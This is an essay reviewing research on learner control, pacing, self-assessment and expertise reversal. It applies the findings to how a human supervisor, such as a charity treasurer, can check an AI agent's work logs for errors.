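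The slow assistant was also Socratic, meaning it guided students with questions instead of giving them answers. Its success might therefore be due to the questions, the slower pace or both, because a student who has to explain what a loop does before getting help with it is practising as well as waiting.

Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, randomly assigned 132 students in a Python course to one of four AI assistants. Two were Socratic, asking only questions, and two gave brief explanations without full solutions. In each pair, one assistant could see the problem and the student's code. Students with the Socratic assistant that could see their work gave it the lowest rating for helping them finish, 3.53 out of 5, compared with 4.12 to 4.27 for the others. Afterwards, the researchers asked all the students to find and explain a bug they had already fixed,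 and the groups did not differ significantly.

The Socratic style could also take up a lot of students' time. When the Socratic assistant could not see their work, students sent it an average of 11.1 messages per problem, compared with 4.1 to 5.1 in the other groups. One student described being answered with more questions as "circle reasoning". Among students whose Socratic assistant could see their work, 23 percent turned to another chatbot, compared with 9 to 15 percent in the other groups, although this difference could be due to chance.

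These results do not contradict those from Irvine, because Eastwood and colleagues did not test what students remembered later. The tasks were also easy enough that 128 of the 132 students solved all three. But an assistant that slows people down can only help them learn if they keep using it.

A much larger trial better shows when extra time is useful. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) had more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee practise mathematics on the same platform, with or without an AI tutor. The tutor avoided giving answers and took pupils through their mistakes. In the first exercise, pupils with the tutor completed about one question fewer and spent about 1.6 minutes longer on a question, but they answered correctly more often. After a mistake, they were also more likely to get the next attempt right.

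The researchers also tested a rule that held some pupils back until they had answered three questions in a row correctly. The rule increased practice and raised the share of pupils who reached three in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but by itself it produced no clear gain on a test a week later. Among pupils under this rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher than those without it on the first kind of question they had practised, though this gain was only marginally significant. The results suggest that delay itself does little and that the benefit depends on how people use the extra time.

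### Setting the pace, slowing down and stopping between steps

"Self-paced" lessons often combine three features that can occur separately: the learner sets the pace, the system is slow by design, and the material comes in segments. When there are segments, one person or program can decide where each one ends and another can decide when the next one starts.

| Experiment | Who chose where to stop | Who chose when to go on | Result |
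|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and Chandler | Program | Learner | Better transfer, but not retention |
| Hasler and colleagues, segments | Program | Learner | Better on difficult questions |
| Hasler and colleagues, stop and play buttons | Learner | Learner | Better on difficult questions, though children rarely used the buttons |
| Biard and colleagues, pause button | Learner | Learner | Learned the procedure less well than with automatic stops |
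| Biard and colleagues, automatic stops | Program | Learner | Learned the procedure best |
| Spanjers and colleagues, two-second pauses | Program | Program | Novices learned more efficiently, with no difference for others |

Learners benefited whenever the program chose where to stop, whether or not they also chose when to go on. When learners had to choose the stopping points, the results were mixed. The clearest evidence that segments can help without giving learners any control comes from the two-second pauses in an animation about calculating probabilities. The evidence on who benefits is less clear. In the meta-analysis, people with high prior knowledge gained more in retention, although Mayer expects segments to help mainly inexperienced learners.

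Letting people set the pace works better than slowing everything down. Spanjers and colleagues describe an experiment with a slideshow about gears. Students who could move to the next slide or repeat the previous one learned more than students who watched a fast or slow version without control, though the difference was significant only for those with little prior knowledge. Being able to repeat a slide may explain some of the difference.

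Why people think a lesson has paused seems to matter less to their learning than the pause itself. In *Buffering*, a study of automatic pauses in videos, viewers learned equally well whether they attributed the pauses to a teaching purpose or to technical faults.

### What carries over to an agent's log

An agent's log is more like a printed page than an animation, because the entries stay in place and a supervisor can reread them later. Pausing the agent is therefore unlikely to help her understand its work the way pausing an animation helps a student, unless she is watching it click through web pages live or can see only its latest step. A pause may still give her time to stop an action before it happens.

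Relating many things at once is still hard when there is a lasting record. Suppose that in entry 3 of its log, the charity treasurer's agent decides how to read dates, and that applying this decision to a gift in entry 240 produces an error. She has to connect the two entries to see the error, and pausing the agent at entry 240 won't remind her of entry 3. A log that showed both entries together would help her more than pausing.

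Stops between steps are more likely to carry over to agents, because they can show the structure of a long log as well as that of a video. The agent could stop after reading the lists, after matching the donors, after assigning gifts to tax years and before sending the receipts. At the third stop, the treasurer would see the dates by themselves, including a gift written 04/05 that the agent had recorded as 5 April. When she chose when to pause, she looked at the progress bar and the total. She might still miss the wrong date, and learners did not have to find mistakes in any of these pacing experiments.

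The case for slowing an agent down is weaker. Tran and colleagues judged their assistants by how much students learned and remembered, which is not a supervisor's main concern. Extra time helps a supervisor only if she uses it to check something. She can also avoid the delay more easily than a student can, by switching the agent to a mode that requires fewer approvals.

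## Control over content, order and help

Students who control only the pace of a lesson still see everything in it. If they can also skip topics, change the order or decide when to get help, two students on the same course may study quite different material. On average, though, these choices have made almost no difference to how much students learn.

### Averages across many studies

The main evidence comes from five meta-analyses. *Learner-Control Effects* (Niemiec, Sikorski and Walberg, 1996) covers computer-assisted instruction at all ages, while Kraiger and Jerden (2007) covers only adults. *Updated Meta-Analysis of Learner Control Within Educational Technology* (Karich, Burns and Maki, 2014) updates *Learner-Control Effects* with studies that, according to Education Week (2014), appeared between 1996 and 2012. *Costs and benefits of more learner freedom* (Carolan, Hutchins and colleagues,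 2014) examines adult training for the US Army. The most detailed of the five, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Objective Learner Control in Web-based Instruction* (Landers and Reddock, 2016), covers adults learning from material that a web browser could show.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average effect on learning | Where results differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niemiec and colleagues | 24 studies | Small and negative | 0.07 in elementary school, 0.28 in high school, −0.23 in college |
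| Kraiger and Jerden | 30 studies, 2,655 people | d = 0.19 | 0.34 for pace and navigation, −0.03 for content |
| Karich and colleagues | 29 effects from 18 articles | g = 0.05 | Moderate benefits in social studies and history |
| Carolan and colleagues | 144 effects | g = 0.02 | Better for skills than for recall |
| Landers and Reddock | 62 samples, 97 effects | d = −0.03 for knowledge, 0.18 for skills | Larger benefits in more recent studies |

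The figures for Kraiger and Jerden, and for the three age groups in the first row, come from Landers and Reddock. They also give the overall average in the 1996 meta-analysis as −0.41, which is almost certainly a slip, because it is lower than all three group averages and Niemiec and colleagues describe their own result as small. Weighting the groups by their number of studies gives about −0.04.

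The largest overall average effect, 0.19, would mean that a typical learner with control outscored about 58 percent of learners without it. Across 19 samples, Landers and Reddock found that control had almost no effect (0.01) on how trainees rated their course.

The Army meta-analysis includes 144 effects, but Landers and Reddock point out that its reference list contains only 47 sources on learner control, so it probably counted several results from the same people as independent.

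A larger problem for the whole field is that learners received at least two kinds of control at once in 97 percent of the studies that Landers and Reddock collected. A study might let some learners skip pages, reorder chapters and take as long as they liked, then compare them with learners who could do only some of this or none of it. Landers and Reddock estimated the effect of each kind of control by comparing the studies that included it with those that did not.

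In studies that let trainees skip material, they gained moderately more knowledge and skill but liked the courses slightly less. Skipping may have helped because trainees could spend their limited time on what they didn't know. Control over the order and optional extra material made little difference to learning. However, studies that allowed skipping often allowed reordering too, so these comparisons cannot fully separate the effects of each kind of control.

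Studies that let people skip practice tests found slightly better knowledge, although Landers and Reddock had expected this option to reduce learning, because recalling something helps fix it in memory. Letting people turn down feedback looked harmful, with an effect of −0.48, but that figure comes from only two studies.

### What an average near zero can hide

An average near zero could mean that control rarely matters. It could also mean that control helps some people and harms others:

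average effect = share of novices × effect on novices + share of experienced learners × effect on experienced learners

Suppose 60 percent of the participants are novices, who lose 0.2 standard deviations when they have to choose, and the other 40 percent are experienced and gain 0.3. The average effect is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0, even though control affected every participant. The study would find a benefit if most participants were experienced, and harm if they were all novices.

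Something like this is likely, because choosing takes up working memory and beginners often misjudge what they already understand. The meta-analyses also show that effects really differ between studies. According to Landers and Reddock, chance and unreliable tests explain only about a third of the variation in the results for knowledge, and just under half for skills.

But these meta-analyses offer little evidence that prior knowledge is the cause. Landers and Reddock sorted participants by whether they were students or employees, which is a poor measure of what they knew about the topic. Niemiec and colleagues note that several earlier reviews found control worked less well for younger and less able students, while others concluded that any student could benefit under the right conditions. Youth and low ability are also different from being a novice, since a gifted professor can be a beginner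 at German. The averages by age also go against the finding about younger students, with college students doing worse than schoolchildren. The idea that control affects novices and experts in opposite ways is therefore plausible but largely untested in this literature. Experiments that measure what people know beforehand are a better test of it.

### Students against a program

In a classic experiment, *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary* (Atkinson, 1972) compared students' own choices with those of a program. The students were 120 Stanford undergraduates who knew no German, and they had about two hours to learn 84 German nouns. On each of 336 trials, they looked at a list of 12 nouns for about ten seconds, typed the English for one of them, and saw the correct answer. A week later, they all took a test on the 84 nouns.

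The four groups of 30 students differed only in how the word for each trial was selected. For one group, the computer picked words at random. Students in another group chose their own, and Atkinson advised them to pick words they did not know. For the remaining two groups, a program chose words using a mathematical model of memory.

The model treats each word as unknown, temporarily known or permanently known. Studying a word can make it known, either temporarily or for good. A mistake on some other word can make the student forget a temporarily known one. The model assumes that only permanently known words will survive until the test. The program uses the student's past answers to estimate the probability that each word is in each state. It then picks the word on the list that is most likely to become permanent if the student studies it next:

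chance of lasting learning = P(temporary) × a + P(unknown) × u

Here a is the chance that studying a temporarily known word once more makes it permanently known, and u is the same chance for an unknown word. Suppose a student has learned *Anzug* (suit) temporarily and does not know *Gipfel* (summit). If a is 0.3 and u is 0.2 (invented figures), the program picks *Anzug*. A student following Atkinson's advice would pick *Gipfel*, because *Anzug* already seems known.

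The simpler version of the program treated all words as equally difficult. The other used separate figures for each word, which Atkinson had estimated from a pilot study.

| How the word was selected | Correct answers a week later |
|---|---|
| Program that allowed for each word's difficulty | 79% |
| Student's own choice | 58% |
| Program that treated all words as equally difficult | 54% |
| Random order | 38% |

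During the study session, the ranking was almost exactly reversed. Students in the random group answered most accurately because they kept getting words they already knew, while those with the best program made the most mistakes. Someone who judged the methods by accuracy during practice would therefore have chosen the random one, which was the least effective.

In a companion article, *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction*, Atkinson concluded that "the learner is not a particularly effective decision maker", though he accepted that a program could take the learner's judgement into account. His conclusion is harsher than his results justify. The students did much better than random selection and about as well as the simpler program, a program the companion article leaves out. The program that beat them had information about how hard other people had found each word, which the students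 could not have known.

### Choosing when practice stays the same

Atkinson's groups practised different words, but researchers studying motor skills have used yoked designs to test whether choosing helps even when two people get the same practice. In an early experiment from 1997, people threw tennis balls at a target with their weaker hand. Some could ask for video feedback on their technique whenever they liked, while others received it on the schedule a partner had chosen. In a later test, those who had chosen when to get feedback threw more accurately.

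Dozens of similar experiments followed, and researchers began to recommend "self-controlled" practice for medical training, physiotherapy and music teaching. *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay, Yantha and colleagues, 2022) pooled 52 results from 2,061 people. On tests at least a day after practice, the average benefit of choosing was g = 0.44, larger than any of the overall averages for learner control.

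That benefit appeared in published experiments, which averaged 0.54, but not in unpublished ones, such as those in theses, which averaged 0.003. The typical experiment had only 36 participants. With 18 people in each group, a difference must reach about 0.68 to be statistically significant. If journals mainly publish significant results, small published experiments like these will show a large average benefit even when the true benefit is tiny.

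Using a statistical model, McKay and colleagues estimated that a non-significant result was only 6 percent as likely to appear in their data as a significant one. Correcting for this bias reduced the average benefit from 0.44 to 0.11. Two other methods gave 0.05 and 0.04, and neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. They also found four experiments whose plans had been made public before the data were collected, and the average benefit in these was 0.02.

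Choice could still have a small benefit, but an experiment would need about 2,600 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.11. Yoked partners are also a weak comparison group, because they get feedback at times that suited somebody else. McKay and colleagues doubt that people who choose for themselves would do better than people with an instructor.

### Relevant and irrelevant choices

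Some of the motor experiments offered choices irrelevant to the skill, such as the colour of a golf ball. McKay and colleagues found that the type of choice made no significant difference. *The autonomy-enhancing effects of choice on cognitive load, motivation and learning* (Schneider, Nebel and colleagues, 2018) reached a different conclusion with reading material, using choices that changed nothing without participants knowing it.

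In the first experiment, 79 pupils at a school in Germany read about desertification. Half of them first chose whether the text should focus on social or natural science, but everyone then read the same text, which covered both. Those who had chosen scored higher on retention (about d = 0.55) and on transfer (about d = 0.63). They also rated their autonomy at least 1.3 points higher on a seven-point scale.

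The second experiment, with 87 younger pupils and a text about musical instruments, added an irrelevant choice between classical and modern background music. Everyone heard the same piece, a modern reworking of Vivaldi. Both choices made pupils feel freer to decide and improved retention, but only the choice of topic improved transfer.

Schneider and colleagues argue that feeling autonomous explains part of the gain in retention, but the evidence for this is weak. In the first experiment, pupils rated their autonomy after taking the test, so those who found the test easy may have felt more autonomous as a result. Their autonomy ratings also had a correlation of 0.95 with their ratings of how easy the material was, so the two questions may have measured much the same impression. The groups were also small, with about 20 pupils in each of the four in the second experiment. After what happened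 to the motor-practice results, gains of this size need a much larger replication.

A more recent experiment found no such gains with a chatbot. *Evaluating the Impact of Learner Control and Interactivity in Conversational Tutoring Systems* describes WritingTutor, which guides students through writing a persuasive essay. The researchers divided 96 students between a version that let them navigate the content and change how the interface looked, a version without these options, and a static tutorial. Tutoring and control may have made the work more enjoyable and given students a greater sense of autonomy, but no two groups differed significantly on these measures. The groups also did not differ significantly in what they learned. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also combined a relevant choice (navigation) with a mostly irrelevant one (appearance),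 so even a clear result would not have shown which mattered.

### Free access to an AI tutor

The best recent evidence in favour of learner control concerns the timing of help. Many teachers worry that students who can consult an AI tutor from the start will let it do their reading for them. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested this with 334 university students in Berlin, who had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text. Another could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third had to read alone for ten minutes before the tutor became available. All then took a test without the text or the tutor, earning 25 cents for each correct answer.

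The researchers had predicted, in a plan registered beforehand, that reading first would work better, but students with free access scored higher. Their scores were 0.34 standard deviations above those of students with only the text, while students who had to read first scored 0.13 above, which was not significant. The gap of 0.21 between the two tutor groups has a p-value of 0.066, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. The abstract calls this gap significant, but it misses the usual threshold of 5 in 100.

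Students with free access to the tutor still read the text, for an average of 5.7 minutes before their first question, and they asked more as the session went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues suggest that clearing up a difficulty immediately is better than saving up questions. But the students who waited also had ten minutes less with the tutor, which may explain some of the gap.

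The experiment is larger than most in this field, and its result went against the researchers' prediction, so it deserves weight. It gives good reason to doubt that forcing people to read first helps them, and weaker reason to think it harms them. Participants took the test straight after the study period, so we don't know how much either group remembered later.

Students were poor judges of what helped them learn. On average, they thought someone should read for 15 to 17 minutes before using the tutor, much longer than the most successful group did. Access to the tutor raised students' confidence in their test scores about equally in both tutor groups, but only the group with free access had clearly learned more.

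### Choosing which parts of an agent's work to inspect

Supervisors face a similar choice when an agent has done more work than they can read. If the findings about learners carry over, letting a supervisor choose which parts of the work to read will do little by itself to help her judge them. The benefit will depend on whether she chooses the parts that contain errors.

Suppose the charity treasurer's agent has recorded 1,000 gifts, 20 of them wrongly, and she has time to check 20. If she recognises every error she looks at, her chance of finding at least one is approximately:

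chance of finding an error = 1 − (1 − e)^20

where e is the proportion of errors among the entries she is choosing from. With a random selection, e is 2 percent and her chance is about 33 percent. If she suspects gifts with ambiguous dates, and a tenth of those are wrong, her chance rises to 88 percent. But if she checks large gifts because they matter most, and only one in 200 of those is wrong, it falls to about 10 percent. Choosing for herself can therefore be much better or much worse than choosing at random.

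Atkinson's students beat random selection partly because they could tell which words they had failed to translate, and they saw the correct answer every time. A supervisor rarely gets this feedback, and if she skips a bad entry, she may never find out. The benefit of skipping in web courses is also hard to transfer to supervision, because a trainee can skip what he already knows, whereas a supervisor can't assume that the entries she skips are correct.

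Software could help by pointing her to the kinds of entry that have gone wrong before, much as the better of Atkinson's programs used the difficulty of each word. Software with a poor model might choose no better than she would, as happened with the simpler program, and past errors are of little help in predicting new kinds. Including some random entries would give her a way to notice errors that neither she nor the software had predicted.

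How a log is displayed may also matter more than the freedom to explore it. Landers and Reddock note that most learners follow the default path through a course even when they can leave it. A supervisor who does the same will mainly inspect what the software shows first. If an agent's test results are behind an optional link, she may never open them.

The Berlin experiment suggests that designers should be cautious about making supervisors read a log before they can ask the agent about it. But the students' tutor drew its answers from a reliable textbook, whereas an agent explaining its own work may repeat its original mistake. If the treasurer asks why a gift is dated 5 April, the agent can answer that the original list says 04/05, which is true but doesn't reveal the error.

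## How well novices judge their own understanding

Learners can use control over pace, content or help well only if they know what they don't yet understand. Atkinson's vocabulary students saw the correct answer after every trial, but most learners have to judge their own understanding, and they tend to overestimate how much they know.

### Judging, deciding and acting

*Metamemory and Education* (Soderstrom, Yue and Bjork, 2015) describes Nelson and Narens's 1990 account of how people manage their own learning as still the standard one. The account distinguishes monitoring, in which people assess what they know, from control, in which they act on that assessment. For example, a student reads a chapter, judges that she hasn't understood it, and decides to reread it with better notes. She then judges her understanding again, and repeats the process until she thinks she knows enough.

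The later steps can't make up for a mistake in the first. Suppose a student plans to stop when he knows 80 percent of the material:

actual knowledge when he stops = target − overestimate

A novice who stops studying when he thinks he knows 80 percent of the material, but overestimates his knowledge by 25 percentage points, stops at 55 percent. He may have a good textbook and plenty of time left, but he sees no reason to use them because his only check on his progress is that faulty judgement.

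People's judgements of how well they know something influence what they choose to study. In a 2008 study, Metcalfe and Finn arranged for people to learn two sets of word pairs equally well but feel less sure of one set. People tended to choose that set for further study.

### Calibration and resolution

A person's judgements can be accurate in two different senses. Calibration is how closely confidence matches actual accuracy, so someone who is 70 percent confident on average and gets 70 percent right is well calibrated. Resolution is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Simple measures of each are:

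calibration gap = average confidence − proportion correct

resolution = average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong

Imagine that Priya and Tom each answer ten questions and get five right.

| Student | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Calibration gap | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Tom | 95% | 75% | 85% | 35 points | 20 points |

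Priya is perfectly calibrated, so she knows she has more to learn, but she can't tell which five answers she got wrong. Tom would pick the right five topics if he had to revise, but because he is 85 percent confident, he may not revise at all. Calibration therefore matters most for deciding whether to stop, and resolution for deciding what to work on.

Supervisors of AI agents also need both. The charity treasurer needs good calibration to decide whether the agent's records need checking. If she has time to check only 20 of the 1,000 gifts, she needs good resolution to pick the doubtful ones.

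### Why material seems better learned than it is

People can't measure the strength of a memory directly. They infer what they know from clues such as how easily they can follow a page, and some of these clues are misleading. *Self-Regulated Learning* (Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell, 2013) compares this inference to a car's speedometer, which calculates speed from the rotation of the wheels.

Soderstrom and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a short lecture on why most calico cats are female. In one version the lecturer stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke without notes. In the other she hunched over the podium and read aloud. Viewers of the polished version predicted they would remember about twice as much, but the two groups learned the same amount. In another experiment, three groups predicted how many word pairs they would recall either immediately, after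 a day or after a week. Their predictions were similar, although recall fell sharply with time.

Study material also tends to show the answer next to the question. Someone who reads that *olvidar* is Spanish for "forget" may find the translation obvious, then fail to produce it when only *olvidar* appears on the test. Bjork and colleagues call this foresight bias. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) warns that a simplistic overview can also leave readers less well calibrated. A supervisor who reads an agent's summary is in a similar position, since she sees its conclusion before trying to reach one herself.

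### Stopping too soon

In a survey of 472 college students, 64 percent said they did not go back to material once they felt they understood it. Similarly, in laboratory studies by Metcalfe and Kornell, students who could drop items from a study list dropped the ones they had just recalled, even though another attempt would have strengthened their memory.

In 2012 Dunlosky and Rawson tested whether poor judgement leads to poor retention. Students studied definitions of technical terms, typed each one from memory and judged how much of their answer was correct. They practised each definition until they had judged it correct three times, so students who overrated their answers stopped practising definitions they had never got right. Two days later, students who had judged their answers more accurately remembered more. The same was true when the researchers improved some students' judgements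 experimentally, so it is less likely that the link exists only because better students both judge and remember better.

Early stopping may be less common outside the laboratory. Bjork and colleagues cite a survey in which students who used flashcards said they normally kept going until they had recalled an answer at least three times. But they usually did this only a day or two before the exam, which is a poor way to retain material long term.

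Students are more sensible about how they divide their time. They usually spend longer on difficult items, but people asked to learn only 6 of 30 items picked easy ones. Metcalfe and Kornell found that people sometimes start with the easiest items they haven't yet mastered and seem to leave an item when they stop making progress, which can improve learning when time is short. The program in Atkinson's experiment similarly chose half-learned words over unknown ones, a strategy that depends on knowing which words are half-learned.

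### Avoiding help and misusing it

Tutoring software often lets students decide when they need a hint. Around 2000, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University studied how school students used the hints in a geometry program. Each further hint was more specific, and the last one practically gave the answer. Students often kept making mistakes without asking for help. When they did ask, they tended to click through to the last hint without reading the earlier ones.

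Of these habits, only avoiding hints is clearly a failure of judgement. A student who makes three mistakes in a row without asking for a hint may well believe that the next attempt will work. A student who clicks through to the answer may know that he doesn't understand the problem but want to finish his homework, in which case better self-assessment would do little for him.

Adults may also use more help than they expect to. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33 percent of a set of simple tasks, but when people could choose for each task, they used it for 47 percent. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved them time or effort.

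### The dispute over Kruger and Dunning

Kruger and Dunning argued in 1999 that when people are bad at something, "their incompetence robs them of the ability to realize it" (quoted in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*). Writing a grammatical sentence, for instance, takes much the same knowledge as recognising an ungrammatical one.

Their best-known evidence came from dividing people into quarters by test score and comparing their actual rank with their own estimate of it. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports the main result, that the lowest quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile (above 62 percent of people), about 50 points too high.

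Critics object that such a pattern can appear even if weak performers have no special difficulty in judging themselves. Imagine a class in which every student estimates their rank by the same rule:

estimated percentile = 65 + 0.2 × (actual percentile − 50)

| Quarter of the class | Average actual percentile | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
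| Third | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

The 65 represents a better-than-average bias, since a student in the middle of the class claims to be well above it. The 0.2 means that estimates reflect only a fifth of the actual differences between students. When two measures are only loosely related, people at the extremes of one tend to be closer to the middle on the other, an effect called regression to the mean. Luck contributes to this effect, because some students score in the lowest quarter on a bad day and are right to think they usually do better.

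The limits of the scale can also contribute to the Dunning–Kruger pattern, because a student who scores zero can't underestimate that score and one with full marks can't overestimate it. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, showed that a statistical model with these limits can produce the pattern without any psychological explanation.

Kruger and Dunning also had evidence that the objection doesn't fully answer. In one of their studies, they gave some participants a short lesson in logic after a logic test. The weakest performers then judged their performance on that test more accurately, as we would expect if they had lacked the knowledge to spot their mistakes. Later studies with large samples, including one with 3,543 people, have also found the effect in verbal and logical reasoning. But *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect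 in creativity* suggests that the effect may not extend to every skill.

The finding that weak performers overrate themselves most has held up, but the explanation for it is less certain. If only weak performers lack insight, a supervisor with a good record can rely on her own sense of when to check. If instead nobody has much insight, and the best performers merely have less room to overrate themselves, a good record doesn't justify that reliance.

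### Judging work done with AI

Without AI, the quality of a person's work gives them some clue to their ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice's essay usually reads like a novice's work, but with AI a novice can produce something that looks like an expert's. The novice may take the essay's quality as a sign of their own understanding.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem. They solved 13.0 on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI, but thought they had solved 16.5.

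Their resolution, meaning how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was also poor. On average, they were 82 percent confident when they were right and 77 percent confident when they were wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one would have the higher confidence about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Participants may have overrated themselves because they overrated ChatGPT. They thought it would have solved almost 18 of the problems by itself, but it averaged 13.7, slightly more than they averaged with its help. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores a little more than others did. A second study of 452 people found the same overall pattern even though it paid them for accurate self-assessment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

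The results also bear on the dispute over Kruger and Dunning's claim that weak performers are worse at judging themselves. When Fernandes and colleagues used a model that separated general overconfidence from random error, weak performers with AI were no worse at judging themselves than strong ones, even though the lowest scorers overestimated by 4.5 problems and the highest by 1.7. Using the same model, they did find such a difference in the earlier sample without AI.

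The size of the overestimate will not be the same with newer systems. Participants used a model from May 2024. A current one would probably solve most of these problems, and an estimate of 16.5 might then be too low. But if people judge their results mainly by what they believe about the AI, their confidence will be accurate only when those beliefs are.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to a supervisor's work. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a result breaks some rule. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. Half of the assertions in the collection were wrong.

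One function returns the items two lists share, without repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. A faulty assertion checked for [1, 1] instead, so it would have failed on the right answer. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, whereas 92 percent recognised the correct one.

| Assertion | Programmers' judgements that were right | Average time when they judged it correct | Average time when they judged it wrong |
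|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.9% | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Wrong | 49.0% | 97 seconds | 123 seconds |

Programmers rejected 49 percent of the wrong assertions and 26 percent of the correct ones, so they could tell them apart to some degree. But their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether their judgement was right or wrong, so it was of almost no use in deciding which assertions to recheck.

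In a follow-up, ten developers explained their thinking aloud. When they looked for a case that would break an assertion, they were usually trying to confirm a suspicion they already had. This is a weakness in the loop of judging and acting, because people tend to run the most revealing check on work that already looks wrong, so they may miss plausible errors. This also fits the timings, since programmers accepted wrong assertions faster than they rejected them.

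Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience or skill in Python made programmers more accurate. The participants were mostly in their twenties and thirties, and few had written many assertions, so the study can't show how specialists would do. The functions were also short, with the intended behaviour described above the code. Supervisors of agents often have to judge much longer work against a vaguer request.

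Stopping too early may be a problem when people use AI, as it is when they study. Aalto University's news item on the study by Fernandes and colleagues, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, reports that stopping after a single prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise.

### What makes people better judges

Experience alone is often not enough for learners to judge how well they have learned. In experiments by Kornell, 90 percent of students learned more when they spread out their practice than when they did it all at once. Afterwards, 72 percent thought that practicing all at once had worked better; that had felt easier, though they had access to their own results.

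Novices judge their understanding better when they take tests with feedback, because they can rely on results instead of a feeling. Soderstrom and colleagues report that people's predictions of their own performance often improve markedly after a few rounds of study and testing. *Opportunities for Self-Evaluation Increase Student Calibration in an Introductory Biology Course* reports a similar improvement among university students.

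People predict what they will remember much more accurately if they wait a while after studying and see only the question when they make the prediction. If they can also see the answer, waiting doesn't help. With longer texts, readers judge their understanding better if they wait and then write a summary or a few keywords from memory first. These methods work because they make people try to produce the answer, as the test will.

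Young children may benefit from practice at judging their own understanding. In *Metacognitive and Cognitive Effects of Different Loci of Instructional Control*, Lee taught 62 third graders the programming language Logo. Children who controlled their own practice, with clear options, minimum requirements and advice on their progress, seemed to improve their self-monitoring more than children whose practice the program controlled. Because they had so much support, the advice may explain the improvement rather than the control.

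Aleven, Koedinger and their colleagues later had the geometry program give students feedback on how they used hints. Students became better at seeking help, and the improvement lasted after the feedback ended, but they did not learn more geometry.

The programmers' results suggest that explanations may not help people working with AI judge their own understanding. Comments describing what an assertion did brought no overall improvement. Compared with no comment, comments that left out part of the assertion raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. Accuracy was 54 percent with these comments and 63 percent without, though this difference could be due to chance. Feedback about people's own thinking may be more useful. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that such feedback led people to hand less of their work over to AI assistants, but people who do more of the work themselves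 can still misjudge the result.

The research on delayed judgements suggests a simple exercise that nobody seems to have tested on supervisors of agents. Before opening the agent's records, the treasurer could take a few gifts from the original list and write down the date and tax year she expects for each. She would write 4 May for the gift marked 04/05, then find 5 April in the agent's version. If she saw the agent's date first, 5 April might look right to her.

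## How expertise changes the guidance people need

The charity treasurer can predict a gift's tax year before looking at the agent's version only because she knows that the British tax year ends on 5 April. A volunteer who has never dealt with tax would need the rule explained first. The treasurer doesn't, and research on learning suggests that the explanation might even hinder her.

### How guidance stands in for missing knowledge

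Kalyuga and colleagues (2003) named this pattern in *The expertise reversal effect*, a review of earlier experiments.

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains the effect in terms of schemas, organised patterns of knowledge in long-term memory. A schema takes up the space of one item in working memory, however much it contains. Schemas also direct attention. Someone who recognises a type of problem knows what to look at and what to do first, while someone without the schema has to get that direction from elsewhere or search by trial and error.

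A beginner given only the equation 4(x − 3) = 20 may try out numbers, or move the 3 across before dealing with the bracket, and then check whether the result makes sense. Keeping track of the goal, the rules and the failed attempts fills working memory, which leaves little room for learning how to solve such equations. Even a beginner who finds x = 8 may not know how to solve the next equation.

A worked example shows every step. Multiplying out the bracket gives 4x − 12 = 20, adding 12 to both sides gives 4x = 32, and dividing by 4 gives x = 8. The beginner no longer has to search for the next step and can concentrate on why each step follows from the last. Later, a schema will provide this guidance instead.

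A student who has solved dozens of these equations divides both sides by 4, sees that x − 3 = 5 and answers 8. If she has to study a worked example that uses a different method, she must work out how the two methods correspond and whether both are valid. This uses up working memory and teaches her little. She would learn more from a harder equation. For people between novice and expert, Kalyuga argues, knowledge and guidance can complement each other. A student who can multiply out brackets but gets confused by minus signs needs help only with the signs.

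Experts may find it hard to ignore guidance they don't need. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment with extracts from Shakespeare's plays. Some readers had only the original text, and others also had a line-by-line translation into modern English with explanatory notes. Novices learned more with the notes, but Shakespeare experts did better without them. The experts who had the notes reported higher cognitive load, because they could not help checking the notes against their own interpretations.

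Unneeded guidance may also discourage people. In another study that Kalyuga describes, university students kept journals about what they were learning in a psychology course, and some received prompts to help them write. The prompts helped at first but made no difference to learning in the second half of the semester. By then, students with prompts were less motivated and made less effort than those without.

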